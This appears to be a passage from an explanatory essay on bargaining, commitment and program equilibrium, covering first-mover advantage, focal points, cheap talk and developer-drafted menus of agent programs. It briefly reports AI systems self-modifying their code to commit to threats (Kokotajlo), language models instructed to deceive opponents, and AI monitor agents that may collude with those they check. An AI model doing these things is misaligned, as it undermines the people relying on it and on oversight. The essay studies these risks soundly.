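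In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested a less wasteful rule, under which each player receives the share that the other considers fair for it. Player 1 would get 3 and player 2 would get 5, so both do better than under mutual refusal. If each player considers only its own favourite outcome fair, the rule leads to the Pareto meet minimum. In the Scheduling Game, for example, fair points of (3, 1) and (1, 3) give (1, 1).

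The drawback is that a player's claim no longer affects its own payoff. Player 2 gets 5 whether it calls (5, 5), (3, 7) or (2, 8) fair, but these claims give player 1 payoffs of 5, 3 and 2. Other commenters pointed out that player 2 could therefore hurt player 1 without lowering its own payoff, or threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version reduces player 2's payoff for each step away from player 1's fair point, and even a small reduction gives player 2 a reason to moderate its claim. A larger reduction is a stronger deterrent but wastes more when the disagreement is sincere.

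### The fair point is an input

None of these rules explains why (5, 5) is fair. Yudkowsky asks readers to assume a "magical" definition of the fair outcome, and notes that the two players' payoffs have no common unit, so there is no standard way to divide them evenly. *Cooperative Oracles*, which turns his proposal into a formal model, takes as given a "fair set" for each player, made up of the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

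Random refusal enforces other splits equally well. If player 1 considers (7, 3) fair, it can accept a proposal of (5, 5) less than a third of the time. Player 2 then expects less than 2 + 3 × 1/3 = 3 from proposing (5, 5), and would do better to settle for 3. Player 2 could use the same method to defend (3, 7). Whoever writes such a program must still choose its fair point, just as whoever writes a split program must choose *s*.

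## What changes when one side commits first

In every version of the program game so far, the players submit their programs at the same time. In this section, player 1 submits first, and player 2 reads that program before choosing its own. Player 1 cannot change its program afterwards.

In fight-or-relinquish, suppose player 1 first submits P(0.79), the split program that gives player 1 the prize 79% of the time. Player 2 gets 2.1 by submitting the same text and at most 2 by submitting anything else, so it submits P(0.79) and the payoffs are (7.9, 2.1). Player 1 can foresee this, so it could offer player 2 only 2.01. It cannot get more than 8, because player 2 can always secure 2 by fighting. If player 2 submits first, it can take nearly all the surplus in the same way.

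This reasoning selects a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which each choice is the player's best when it is made, even in situations that never arise. Suppose player 2 announces that it will submit P(0.5) whatever player 1 does. Player 1 has no reason to believe this, because once player 1 has submitted P(0.79), carrying out the plan would lower player 2's payoff from 2.1 to 2. Ruling out threats that a player would not carry out leaves every efficient split in place when players submit simultaneously, but only the split that most favours the first player when they submit in sequence.

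When player 1 commits first, the players are no longer in the same position, so the symmetry argument for (3, 3) fails even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1 can submit a program that cooperates 34% of the time if player 2's program always cooperates, and always defects otherwise. Player 2 then gets 1.02 by always cooperating and at most 1 by doing anything else. If player 2 always cooperates, player 1 gets 3.66.

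Player 1 needs a conditional program to do this. If player 1 could commit only to a fixed action in fight-or-relinquish, player 2 would fight regardless, and player 1 would get at most 2. *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021) connects the two cases to older economic models. Committing to a fixed plan that others respond to gives a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, named after a 1934 model of a dominant firm. Committing to a rule that bases one's action on the other player's choice gives a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*.

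### The power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see this, she must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

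Schelling then imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. Whoever first makes a firm offer wins, because the other person can only take it or leave it. A buyer can get a similar result by sending an agent who has no authority to pay more than $16,000 and cannot reach the board of directors for new instructions. A submitted program is an agent of this kind. The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), later reissued as Schelling (1980).

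As Bastianello and Ismail point out, Schelling does not entirely settle whether his bargainers move in sequence or simultaneously. His examples show that this can affect the outcome. If a buyer and seller bargain by letter, and a signed offer binds its author before it arrives, each may sign before reading the other's. They are then bound to incompatible prices and there is no sale. Schelling adds that a person known to be unreachable may have an advantage, because news of the other side's commitment cannot deter him from making his own.

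### When both sides try to be first

Suppose each player in fight-or-relinquish chooses, without seeing the other's choice, either to commit immediately to demanding 7.9 or to wait. A player who waits accepts the other's demand. If both wait, they share equally.

| | Player 2 commits | Player 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 commits** | 2, 2 | 7.9, 2.1 |
| **Player 1 waits** | 2.1, 7.9 | 5, 5 |

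The equal split is not an equilibrium here, since either player could get 7.9 by committing. In the one equilibrium that treats the players alike, each commits with probability 29/30, so they clash 93% of the time and expect about 2.2 each. The risk of a clash does little to deter them because waiting when the opponent commits earns only 0.1 more than clashing. A player who hopes to be first has no reason to leave the other more than it must. But if players who committed early demanded only 6, each would commit a third of the time, they would clash in one case out of nine, and each would expect 4.67.

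*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this situation for agents that choose only by expected consequences and disregard how their options arose. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect the other side to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. An agent comes second if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which started earlier. So a program that can predict its opponent may put its owner at a disadvantage if the owner adapts to the prediction.

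Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might fail to foresee and avoid a disastrous clash, because the race to commit rewards them for acting before they have thought it through. All of them would benefit from learning more first, but each can gain by committing sooner. Even if costly fights are rare among people, he argues, they might be less rare among AI systems, which could bind themselves more easily by altering their own code and might care less about their reputations. He presents these claims tentatively and is not certain that the problem is serious.

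### Threats written into smart contracts

In Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach's model of smart contracts, players move one after another through a tree of choices, and a player commits by deploying a contract that removes some of its own future options. Deploying first is never a disadvantage, because a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) gives an example. Player 2 has a coin worth 1 and may give it to player 1, who can then choose to destroy both players. Without contracts, player 2 keeps the coin because player 1 would never carry out the threat. If player 1 can first deploy a contract that triggers destruction unless player 2 hands over the coin, player 2 hands it over. The payoffs to players 1 and 2 change from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and neither player is destroyed.

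A game is *Stackelberg resilient* if adding contracts that commit players to strategies, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Of two published escrow schemes, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, one is resilient and the other is not. In the second, a seller can deploy a contract that makes it rational for the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that arrived, and the buyer then loses a deposit.

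*Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes an attack on auctions that most of the participants would welcome. One bidder, the leader, commits to bidding almost nothing if all the others commit to bidding slightly less than that. If anyone refuses, the leader bids as in an ordinary auction, or a little higher. The leader gets an item almost free, and the others enter a lottery for the remaining items.

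Suppose a seller has two identical items, and there are three bidders who value a single item at 6, 8 and 10, respectively. In an ordinary auction where winners pay their own bids, the bidders with values of 8 and 10 each pay just over 6. The table shows each bidder's expected gain, ignoring the tiny bids in the lottery.

| First to commit | Bidder with value 6 | Bidder with value 8 | Bidder with value 10 |
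|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Bidder with value 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Bidder with value 8 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Bidder with value 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

All three bidders gain from the attack no matter who leads it, but each gains most by leading. Their gains come at the expense of the seller, whose revenue falls from about 12 to almost nothing. The contracts let the bidders cooperate, and the order in which the bidders deploy their contracts determines how they split the gains.

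The attack fails if the bidders' values are too far apart. Someone who values an item at 13 would rather pay 6 for it than take an even chance of getting it free. Landis and Schwartzbach show that with many bidders whose values are spread evenly over a range, the attack almost always works if bidders outnumber items by less than 53%. The attack also applies in theory to the auction the Ethereum blockchain uses to decide which transactions to process.

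Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach give a fast method for finding the best contract in games with two contracts where players can see all earlier moves. They also prove that the general problem is *PSPACE-hard*, so a fast method for all large games is very unlikely. A player who commits first in a complicated game may therefore commit to a contract that is not the best one.

### A second player who is known to refuse

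Suppose player 1 knows, before submitting a program, that player 2 will fight any program that gives player 2 less than 5. Player 1 then does best by submitting P(0.5). Player 2 can achieve the same effect by refusing poor offers at random, as described earlier.

This policy protects player 2 only if player 1 learns of it before committing, so in effect player 2 has moved first. Player 2 can also use the policy to demand more than an equal share. If player 1 knows that player 2 will refuse anything below 7.9, player 2 gets 7.9. When players rely on reputations for refusal, the contest therefore takes place earlier, while they are acquiring those reputations.

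A policy of refusing greedy demands also deters them only if player 1 can tell which opponents hold it, or if it is very common. Otherwise, a greedy demand can still benefit player 1 on average if enough opponents would accept it. Those who refuse then get 2, even if many others share their policy.

A player can also threaten to punish an opponent for adopting such a policy. Landis and Schwartzbach illustrate this with Britain's letters of last resort, in which a new prime minister tells submarine commanders whether to retaliate if a nuclear strike destroys the government. An order to retaliate would normally deter an attack. But suppose an enemy can learn the letter's contents and has already ordered its own submarines to strike if the letter contains an order to retaliate. Then giving that order would provoke an attack.

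### Responding to how the other side came to commit

Kokotajlo's agents are easy to exploit because they ignore history. A program could instead refuse any demand from a player who had rushed to commit in order to exploit it, but accept the same demand from a player who had no such aim. If rushing led only to a fight, players would gain nothing by it.

A program's source code alone does not show why its owner submitted it. The text of P(0.7) is the same whether its owner wanted to commit first or thought 7 was a fair share. A blockchain can record which program was submitted first, but not the owner's motive.

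Players would also need to agree on what counts as exploitation. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that each commit to punishing bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, so they end up in an all-out war. In the earlier version of fight-or-relinquish in which player 1 may receive at most 6, the two solutions differ by only 0.6 units. If each player adopts the solution that favours it and punishes the other for demanding more than that solution allows, they fight and lose all 6 units of surplus.

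A policy of punishing players who rush to commit can therefore remove the reward for rushing, but only among players who already know about the policy and agree on what counts as rushing and exploitation. Otherwise, players have an incentive to commit to a definition first.

### Commitments that can fail or be withdrawn

Real commitments are rarely absolute. In Schelling's house example, the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. The bet is a firm commitment only if the third party is hard to reach or has reason to refuse.

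Bargainers may still clash when their commitments are weak. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, modelled bargainers who make their demands first and then each learn privately how much they would lose by backing down. According to Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Crawford showed that when large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

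Unreliable commitments can be tempting. For example, suppose each player in fight-or-relinquish can try to commit to demanding 7, and each attempt succeeds half the time. If only one player is committed, the other accepts 3. If both are committed, they fight, and if neither is, they share equally.

| | Player 2 tries to commit | Player 2 does not try |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 tries to commit** | 4.25, 4.25 | 6, 4 |
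| **Player 1 does not try** | 4, 6 | 5, 5 |

Trying to commit is better whatever the other player does, so both try, and they clash a quarter of the time. The choice of whether to try is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma. This holds as long as attempts succeed less than two-thirds of the time. If they succeed more often, a player does better by holding back when it expects the other to try.

Commitment gives less of an advantage when it wears off over time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) studies bargainers whose commitments lapse at random and who can then make new ones. The bargainers begin with incompatible demands and reach agreement when one side's commitment lapses. The faster commitments lapse, the more equal the terms become, although the bargainers still lose time in a standoff.

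In Dutta (2023), *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, players can back down from their demands at a cost. In each round, they state their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each player can hold firm or accept the other's offer, and accepting costs more the more the player concedes. If both hold firm, they lose time and start again. As these costs become very large, and if the players never follow a plan that both would want to renegotiate, only one efficient division remains. This division, known as the Kalai bargaining solution, depends on the players' patience and the ratio of their costs.

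In the simplest version of Dutta's model, equally patient players receive surpluses in proportion to their costs of backing down. If backing down by one unit costs player 1 twice as much as it costs player 2, player 1 gets 4 of the 6 units of surplus and player 2 gets 2. A player with a larger share loses more from a delay, so it is more willing to back down when the other player demands slightly more, but a higher cost of backing down offsets this.

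Neither player moves first in this model, so neither has a first-mover advantage. But if the players can influence, before bargaining begins, how much they would lose by backing down, each wants to increase its own loss. Schelling's union leaders do this when they persuade their members that anything less than $2 an hour would be a failure. The players then compete before the bargaining, by staking their reputations.

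With more than two players, the voting rule also matters. In *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, players can declare that they will reject any proposal below a threshold, and each declaration binds with some probability. An inefficient equilibrium always exists if agreement must be unanimous, but every equilibrium is efficient if a majority is enough. A majority can leave out someone who demands too much, while two players dividing a surplus always need each other's agreement.

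### Choosing the order of commitments

A neutral organiser could set the order in which players can commit. *Sequential Commitment Games* (Arieli, Babichenko and Tennenholtz, 2015) considers an organiser who knows which choices the players will face but not their payoffs. Before play begins, the organiser goes through these choices in a fixed order and asks the player who makes each one whether it wants to commit to an action. Commitments are voluntary, public and unconditional.

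In their example, player 1 chooses left or right, and player 2 sees this and then chooses between two outcomes.

| | Player 2's first option | Player 2's second option |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 goes left** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Player 1 goes right** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Without commitments, player 1 expects player 2 to choose (1, 4) after a move to the left, so it goes right and the outcome is (2, 2), though both would prefer (3, 3). Asking player 1 to commit first does not help. If player 1 declined, player 2 could commit to (1, 4) on the left and (0, 0) on the right, leaving player 1 with at most 1. Player 1 therefore commits to going right and secures 2.

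Arieli and colleagues prove that with two players, one kind of order gives an efficient outcome whatever the payoffs. In this order, the organiser asks about each choice immediately after asking about all the choices that could follow it. Here, the organiser asks player 2 about both of its choices before asking player 1. Player 2 commits to (0, 0) on the right and (1, 4) on the left, so player 1 goes left and the outcome is (1, 4).

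This is efficient, but player 1 gets 1 instead of the 2 it would have had without commitments. The organiser prevents waste only by giving one player the first-mover advantage. In some four-player games, no order guarantees efficiency. The theorem also covers only outcomes in the game itself. In fight-or-relinquish, no cell gives both players more than 2, so (2, 2) already counts as efficient and the method captures none of the surplus available through a lottery.

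Commitments can also be organised so that nobody is bound until everyone has agreed. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action for itself, sees the other proposals, and then decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if every agent commits, and otherwise each acts freely. Under these rules, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and no player has to risk committing alone.

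A player who proposes early cannot bind the other, because a proposal takes effect only when both accept it. If the players of fight-or-relinquish could include a shared lottery in their proposals, they could agree to any split from (8, 2) to (2, 8). But either could refuse a proposal in the hope of a better one, so they would still need another way to choose among the splits.

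## Talk, convention and the menu of programs

Players who cannot settle on a split within the program game may do so before it begins. One split may seem so obvious that each player expects the other to choose it. The players may also talk first, or get their programs from someone who has already chosen the split.

### Splits that stand out

A *focal point* is an equilibrium that players expect each other to choose because something they all know makes it stand out. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) traces the idea to Schelling. He imagined two army commanders who both want to stop advancing without a battle but cannot communicate. A river between them may seem the natural place to stop. This boundary may leave one army with the better land, but if each side expects the other to stop at the river, the commander with the worse land has little choice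 but to accept it.

Isoni and colleagues distinguish focal points that depend on payoffs from those that depend on labels. In fight-or-relinquish, P(0.5) stands out because it gives both players the same payoff. P(0.7) could stand out because of a label if, say, a programming manual printed it as its worked example and each player knew the other had read the manual. The manual would change no payoffs, but it might change what the players expect of each other.

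The player who would get the smaller share follows such a cue only when confident that the other player will too. If the players choose between P(0.3) and P(0.7), the earlier calculation implies that player 2 follows the manual only if it thinks there is more than a five-in-six chance that player 1 will. For player 1, the threshold is only one in six.

Equality can also mean more than one split. In a 1979 experiment by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, which Isoni and colleagues describe, two people divided 100 points. Each point gave its holder a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. People who knew only their own prize often agreed on 50 points each. When both knew both prizes, they often equalised their expected earnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, 50 points each gives expected earnings of $10 and $2.50. To expect $4 each, the person with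 the $20 prize must get 20 points and the other 80. Two authors who both believe in equal shares could therefore write different numbers into their programs.

### How people respond to a cue that favours one side

The choice between P(0.3) and P(0.7) is like a *Battle of the Sexes*, a game in which both players want to match but each prefers a different match. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008), in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, tested whether labels help people match in such games. Two people separately chose X or Y and got nothing unless they chose the same letter. When matching on either letter paid each person $5, 76% chose X, so two people paired at random would match 64% of the time.

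In other versions, one match paid the first player more and the other paid the second player more. The player who did better got $5.10, $6 or $10, and the other always got $5. The expected rates of matching fell to 38%, 46% and 47% respectively, all below the 50% that coin tosses would give.

How people failed to match depended on how much was at stake. With $6 or $10 on offer, most players on each side chose the letter that favoured themselves. With $5.10, the players whom X favoured chose it less often than the others did. If the two groups were the same size, the reported rates imply that about a quarter of the favoured players chose X, compared with about three-quarters of the others, so many pairs failed to match because both players gave way. Crawford and colleagues suggest that people reason only a few steps ahead, so two players who each expect the other to grab the extra ten cents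 will both give way. Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen later tripled the payoffs and found that, in games with a conflict of interest, people followed the label no more often than they had at the lower payoffs.

In these experiments, people had to make identical choices, as the owners of split programs do. *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) used a rule closer to Nash's demand game. Two players saw a grid with a base for each player and two discs worth money. Each claimed discs without seeing the other's claim. If they claimed different discs, each kept what they had claimed, but if both claimed the same disc, neither got anything. In some games one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others both discs were equally far from the two bases. The table shows the average share of the available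 money that players captured.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | No disc nearer to either base |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

Position helped a great deal when the discs were equally valuable and hardly at all when one was worth ten times the other. A short calculation suggests why. When the discs are worth 6 and 5, a player whose nearer disc is the less valuable one gains by taking it if the other player takes their own nearer disc more than 6/11, or 55%, of the time. In the experiment, 76% of the players on one side and 78% on the other took the nearer disc, so players on both sides gained by following the cue. When the discs are worth 8 and 3, the threshold rises to 73%, but only 66% and 62% took the nearer disc, so a player on the worse side would have earned more on average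 by reaching for the better disc. In the choice between P(0.3) and P(0.7), where the threshold is 83%, a cue of the same strength would also fail.

Conflict might matter less if people did not know exactly what the other side stood to gain. *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea by hiding some of the values. People who knew only their own values matched no more often than people who could see that their interests conflicted, and perhaps less often. People who knew neither side's exact values matched more often, but less often than people who knew their interests did not conflict.

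An equal compromise can attract people even when another option would pay one of them more and the other no less. Marco Faillo, Alessandra Smerilli and Robert Sugden let pairs choose among three matches that paid (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9), and 69% chose the third, the only one that paid both players equally. When the third match paid (9, 8) instead, it still stood out from the other two, but only 5.6% chose it.

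A sense of entitlement can draw people away from an equal split. In a 1992 experiment by Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, two players each held four cards and could earn £10 by pooling four aces. They stated their demands separately and got nothing if the demands added up to more than £10. These rules applied no matter who had contributed which aces.

| Aces held | Demanded £5 | Demanded a share in proportion to their aces |
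|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 33% (£2.50) |
| Two | 95% | 95% (£5) |
| Three | 52% | 12% (£7.50) |

Another 24% of the players with three aces demanded £6, between the two obvious answers. That compromise still failed against an opponent who demanded £5.

All these experiments measured both how people tried to divide the gains and whether they agreed. They support P(0.5) as the most likely choice of two people who cannot talk, but they do not fully explain its appeal. Isoni and colleagues point out that people may choose equal payoffs because they dislike inequality or want to follow a norm, and not only because they expect others to choose them. A player who cares only about its own payoff would choose equality only because it expects its opponent to, so it has no reason to insist on an equal split with an opponent who expects a different one.

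### Talking before the programs go in

*Cheap talk* is communication that does not directly affect payoffs or commit anyone to an action. It achieves little in ordinary fight-or-relinquish, because a player who promises to relinquish still does better by fighting, no matter what the other player does. Programs make such talk more useful. If player 1 says that it will submit P(0.5) and player 2 believes it, both do best to submit P(0.5), and player 1 gains nothing by misleading player 2. Kalai and colleagues therefore think it "fairly likely" that a buyer and seller who can talk will sign the same contract.

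An agreement on P(0.7) would hold for the same reason, so the players can still disagree about which program to choose. Under Rabin's result on talk before play, each player gets at least its Pareto meet minimum (its payoff in the efficient outcome it likes least) if the players know each other's strategies. If the only programs are P(0.3) and P(0.7), that minimum is 3. A player who knows that the other will never give way can accept the other's proposal and get 3, rather than hold out and get 2.

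A simple model of talk shows how little more than this a player may get. Suppose both players announce a number at the same moment. If the numbers match, they submit that program. If not, they fall back on the randomised equilibrium described earlier, which gives each a surplus of 5/6. Let *c* be the probability that a player announces the other's favourite. A player who announces its own favourite expects a surplus of

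5*c* + (5/6)(1 − *c*),

and a player who gives way expects

(1 − *c*) + (5/6)*c*.

The two are equal when *c* is 1/26. Each player's expected payoff is then about 2.994, compared with 2.83 without talk. If the players can make a second pair of announcements after a mismatch, the payoff rises to about 2.99999. Further rounds bring the payoff closer to 3 but never above it.

The players reach this floor even though they still fight most of the time. Talk raises the chance that their programs match only from 28% to 33%, because each player holds out for the agreement it prefers. Other patterns of talk do better. For example, if P(0.5) is available and both players expect to agree on the first proposal that favours neither side, they can settle on it at once. The guarantee is so low because it does not depend on such an expectation.

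The guarantee depends on the players' beliefs being correct. If each is sure that the other will give way in the last round, both hold out to the end, the programs clash, and each player gets 2. The guarantee also depends on which programs the players can submit. If they can submit P(*s*) for any *s*, the guaranteed payoff is again no better than the payoff from fighting.

Talk has a much larger effect when only one side can speak. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper, Douglas DeJong, Robert Forsythe and Thomas Ross on a Battle of the Sexes in which one player got 600 points and the other 200 if they matched. Without communication, the two reached the first player's favourite outcome 19% of the time. When the first player could send a message about its intended choice, they reached it 96% of the time, although the message was not binding. Telling the players only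 that the first player had moved first, and not what the move was, raised the figure from 19% to 62%. The right to speak therefore gave one player most of the gains, much as the right to commit first does in the program game.

When both people can communicate, they tend to look for an equal division. In another experiment with discs, Isoni, Poulsen, Sugden and Kei Tsutsui let each pair bargain for 90 seconds while both players' claims were visible. Players rarely left discs unclaimed. Among the divisions that wasted nothing, they tried to choose the least unequal, and the position of the discs mattered mainly when the discs could not be divided equally.

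Choosing a program can sometimes take the place of talk. Kalai and colleagues imagine two people who must meet to dig up a treasure buried in one of three places. Each lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there, but they cannot communicate. Without commitment devices, they can do no better than meet at the treasure two times in three. Suppose each can instead choose a stubborn device, which commits the player to staying home, or a flexible one, which sends the player to the other's home if the other is stubborn and to the third place if both are flexible. Each player chooses the stubborn device if the treasure is at home and the flexible one otherwise, so they always meet in the right place. This works because both want the same thing, whereas in a contest over a split each player would want to be the stubborn one.

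### What language models have done so far

Language models can now write the programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write Python programs for two games: a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent collects one of that colour. Each match had ten stages, and in each stage both models wrote a new program after reading their opponent's program from the previous stage. Each pairing played ten matches.

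Each model received one of three instructions: maximise your payoff, maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent (the cooperative type), or use deception where it helps (the deceptive type). Models of every type generally earned most against the cooperative type, which lost only moderate amounts to the others. The deceptive models did not do substantially better than their opponents. In simulations where successful types spread, plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population could end up either cooperative or deceptive, depending on its initial mix of types.

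Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report the average payoff of each type, but they did not test how models choose among efficient divisions. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has more than one such division. Mutual cooperation gives each program 3 per round. If one program defects in two of the ten rounds while the other always cooperates, the averages are 3.4 and 2.4, which is also efficient and better for both than the 1 each gets from mutual defection. The researchers classified programs by whether they tried to exploit, imitate or mislead the opponent, not by the division they aimed at. They also acknowledge that the models played only two games, always in pairs, and may have seen similar strategies in their training data.

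Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model to improve one player's program against the other's fixed program, then repeat. They report that this solves several standard coordination games and a task in which agents gather food together. A method that succeeds at coordination may still not determine how gains are divided. If player 2's program started as P(0.7), player 1's best reply would be an exact copy, and improvement would stop there. The same would happen with P(0.3). This suggests that the first program could determine the split, though it is an inference from the definition of a best reply, not one of their results.

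Two studies from 2026 had models choose actions rather than write programs. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) covers a network resource-sharing game and one in which firms decide how much to produce. The models tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and described a situation in which both could gain. Like the simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, that finding is about cooperation.

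*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews fifteen comparisons of language models with people. The models were generally fairer or more cooperative than people in bargaining games, but GPT-4 and other models did worse than people in the Battle of the Sexes. Models that make fair offers when they can propose any division may therefore still fail to coordinate when they must choose between two unequal ones. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may do better.

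### A menu with one split on it

The players may not need to agree on a split if someone else decides which programs they can submit. Kalai and colleagues ask where commitment devices come from. The players might develop them, perhaps as a shared vocabulary for making commitments, or an outside party might supply them. They suggest that an outside designer could offer a limited menu that leads only to efficient outcomes, or only to "fair" ones, though they do not say what would count as fair. They cite Nash's 1953 article as an early proposal of this kind.

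Suppose the menu for fight-or-relinquish contains only P(0.7), and a player who doesn't want it can fight.

| | Player 2 submits P(0.7) | Player 2 fights |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 submits P(0.7)** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Submitting P(0.7) is never worse for a player than fighting, and it is better if the other player submits it too. Both players fighting is still an equilibrium, but if both submit the program, the payoffs are (7, 3). If the menu had contained only P(0.3), the same reasoning would have given (3, 7), so whoever drafts the menu chooses which player gets 7 when both submit the program.

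Player 2 may even prefer a menu with only P(0.7) to one that also includes P(0.3). Player 2 gets 3 from the shorter menu, but if both programs are available and the players randomise, each expects only 2.83. The drafter can therefore make both players better off by removing P(0.3), even though it is player 2's favourite. Removing P(0.7), player 1's favourite, would work equally well.

The drafter therefore has much the same power as a player who commits first, even if it takes no part in the game. It can choose any split that leaves each player slightly more than 2. If player 1 drafts the menu, it can offer P(0.79) alone. A neutral drafter could offer P(0.5) alone, but the theory of program equilibrium gives it no reason to.

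Who pays the drafter could affect which split it chooses. Suppose the drafter is a company that charges for access to the menu. Under P(0.7), player 1 would pay at most 5 units and player 2 at most 1. If the company must charge both players the same fee and needs both to sign up, it can charge at most 1 unit each and collect 2. Under P(0.5), it can charge up to 3 each and collect 6. A single price therefore gives the company a reason to choose the equal split, though a high fee could leave the players with almost none of the gains. If only player 1 pays, the company has a reason to favour player 1.

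Restricted menus exist in practice. Kalai and colleagues mention airline websites, which commit the airline not to discuss options that customers might otherwise raise. They also describe two shops that compete through advertisements in a newspaper, which refuses any advertisement that doesn't determine a price. The newspaper's rule is about clarity, but a gatekeeper who can reject vague offers could also reject offers for other reasons.

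A menu can also benefit the players and harm everyone else. When shops promise to match a competitor's price, they can keep prices at the level a monopolist would charge, at the customers' expense. A drafter who represented the customers would want to leave such promises off the menu. Duclaux and colleagues have a similar aim for AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work. They treat how much the agents can learn about each other as something a designer can control, because agents that can read each other well may collude.

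A menu fixes the split only if players cannot write their own programs. Otherwise P(0.7) is just a suggestion, like the example in the programming manual, and each player must guess whether the other will follow it. The suggestion may still last because, as in the earlier model of learned conventions, player 2s who are used to P(0.7) do best to keep using it until more than a quarter of the player 1s they meet have switched to P(0.5).

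### When developers supply the programs

Companies that develop AI agents could come to draft such menus. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe agents that act for a particular person or organisation, called the *principal*, for example by negotiating supply contracts or managing a bank account. The principal receives the payoff, but the developer may have chosen the agent's default instructions or the template for its programs. In their experiments, the same model wrote more exploitative programs when the researchers told it to use deception. They did not study developers who issue templates that specify a split, so the application to developers is an inference from the theory.

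The first case is a developer that supplies the agents on both sides. If every agent submits the developer's template, all the programs match and nobody fights. A template containing P(0.7) gives 7 to every principal in player 1's position and 3 to every principal in player 2's. If the principals cannot change the template, their only choice is whether to use the agent. They may not know that the template also sets the split, because they see only that it prevents fights.

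Each meeting has one of the developer's customers on each side, so every efficient split gives them an average of 5. The developer therefore could not choose between these splits by maximizing its customers' average payoff, and would have to decide how to weigh one group of customers against the other.

A developer whose customers are mostly on one side faces a different incentive. Suppose 80% of its customers are in player 1's position, and they all deal with other companies' customers who accept the same template. Under P(0.5), its customers gain 3 units each. Under P(0.7), they gain an average of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2. Choosing P(0.7) would raise the average but cut the gain of one customer in five from 3 units to 1.

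If two developers issue different templates, their customers' agents may fight every time they meet. Suppose one developer supplies all the player 1s and issues P(0.7), while another supplies all the player 2s and issues P(0.3). The developers then face the same choice as the two players in the original game, but on behalf of all their customers. Unlike two strangers, they can talk beforehand and can see from repeated clashes that their templates don't match. They could agree on a common template, which would benefit every customer, but each developer would still prefer the one that favours its own customers.
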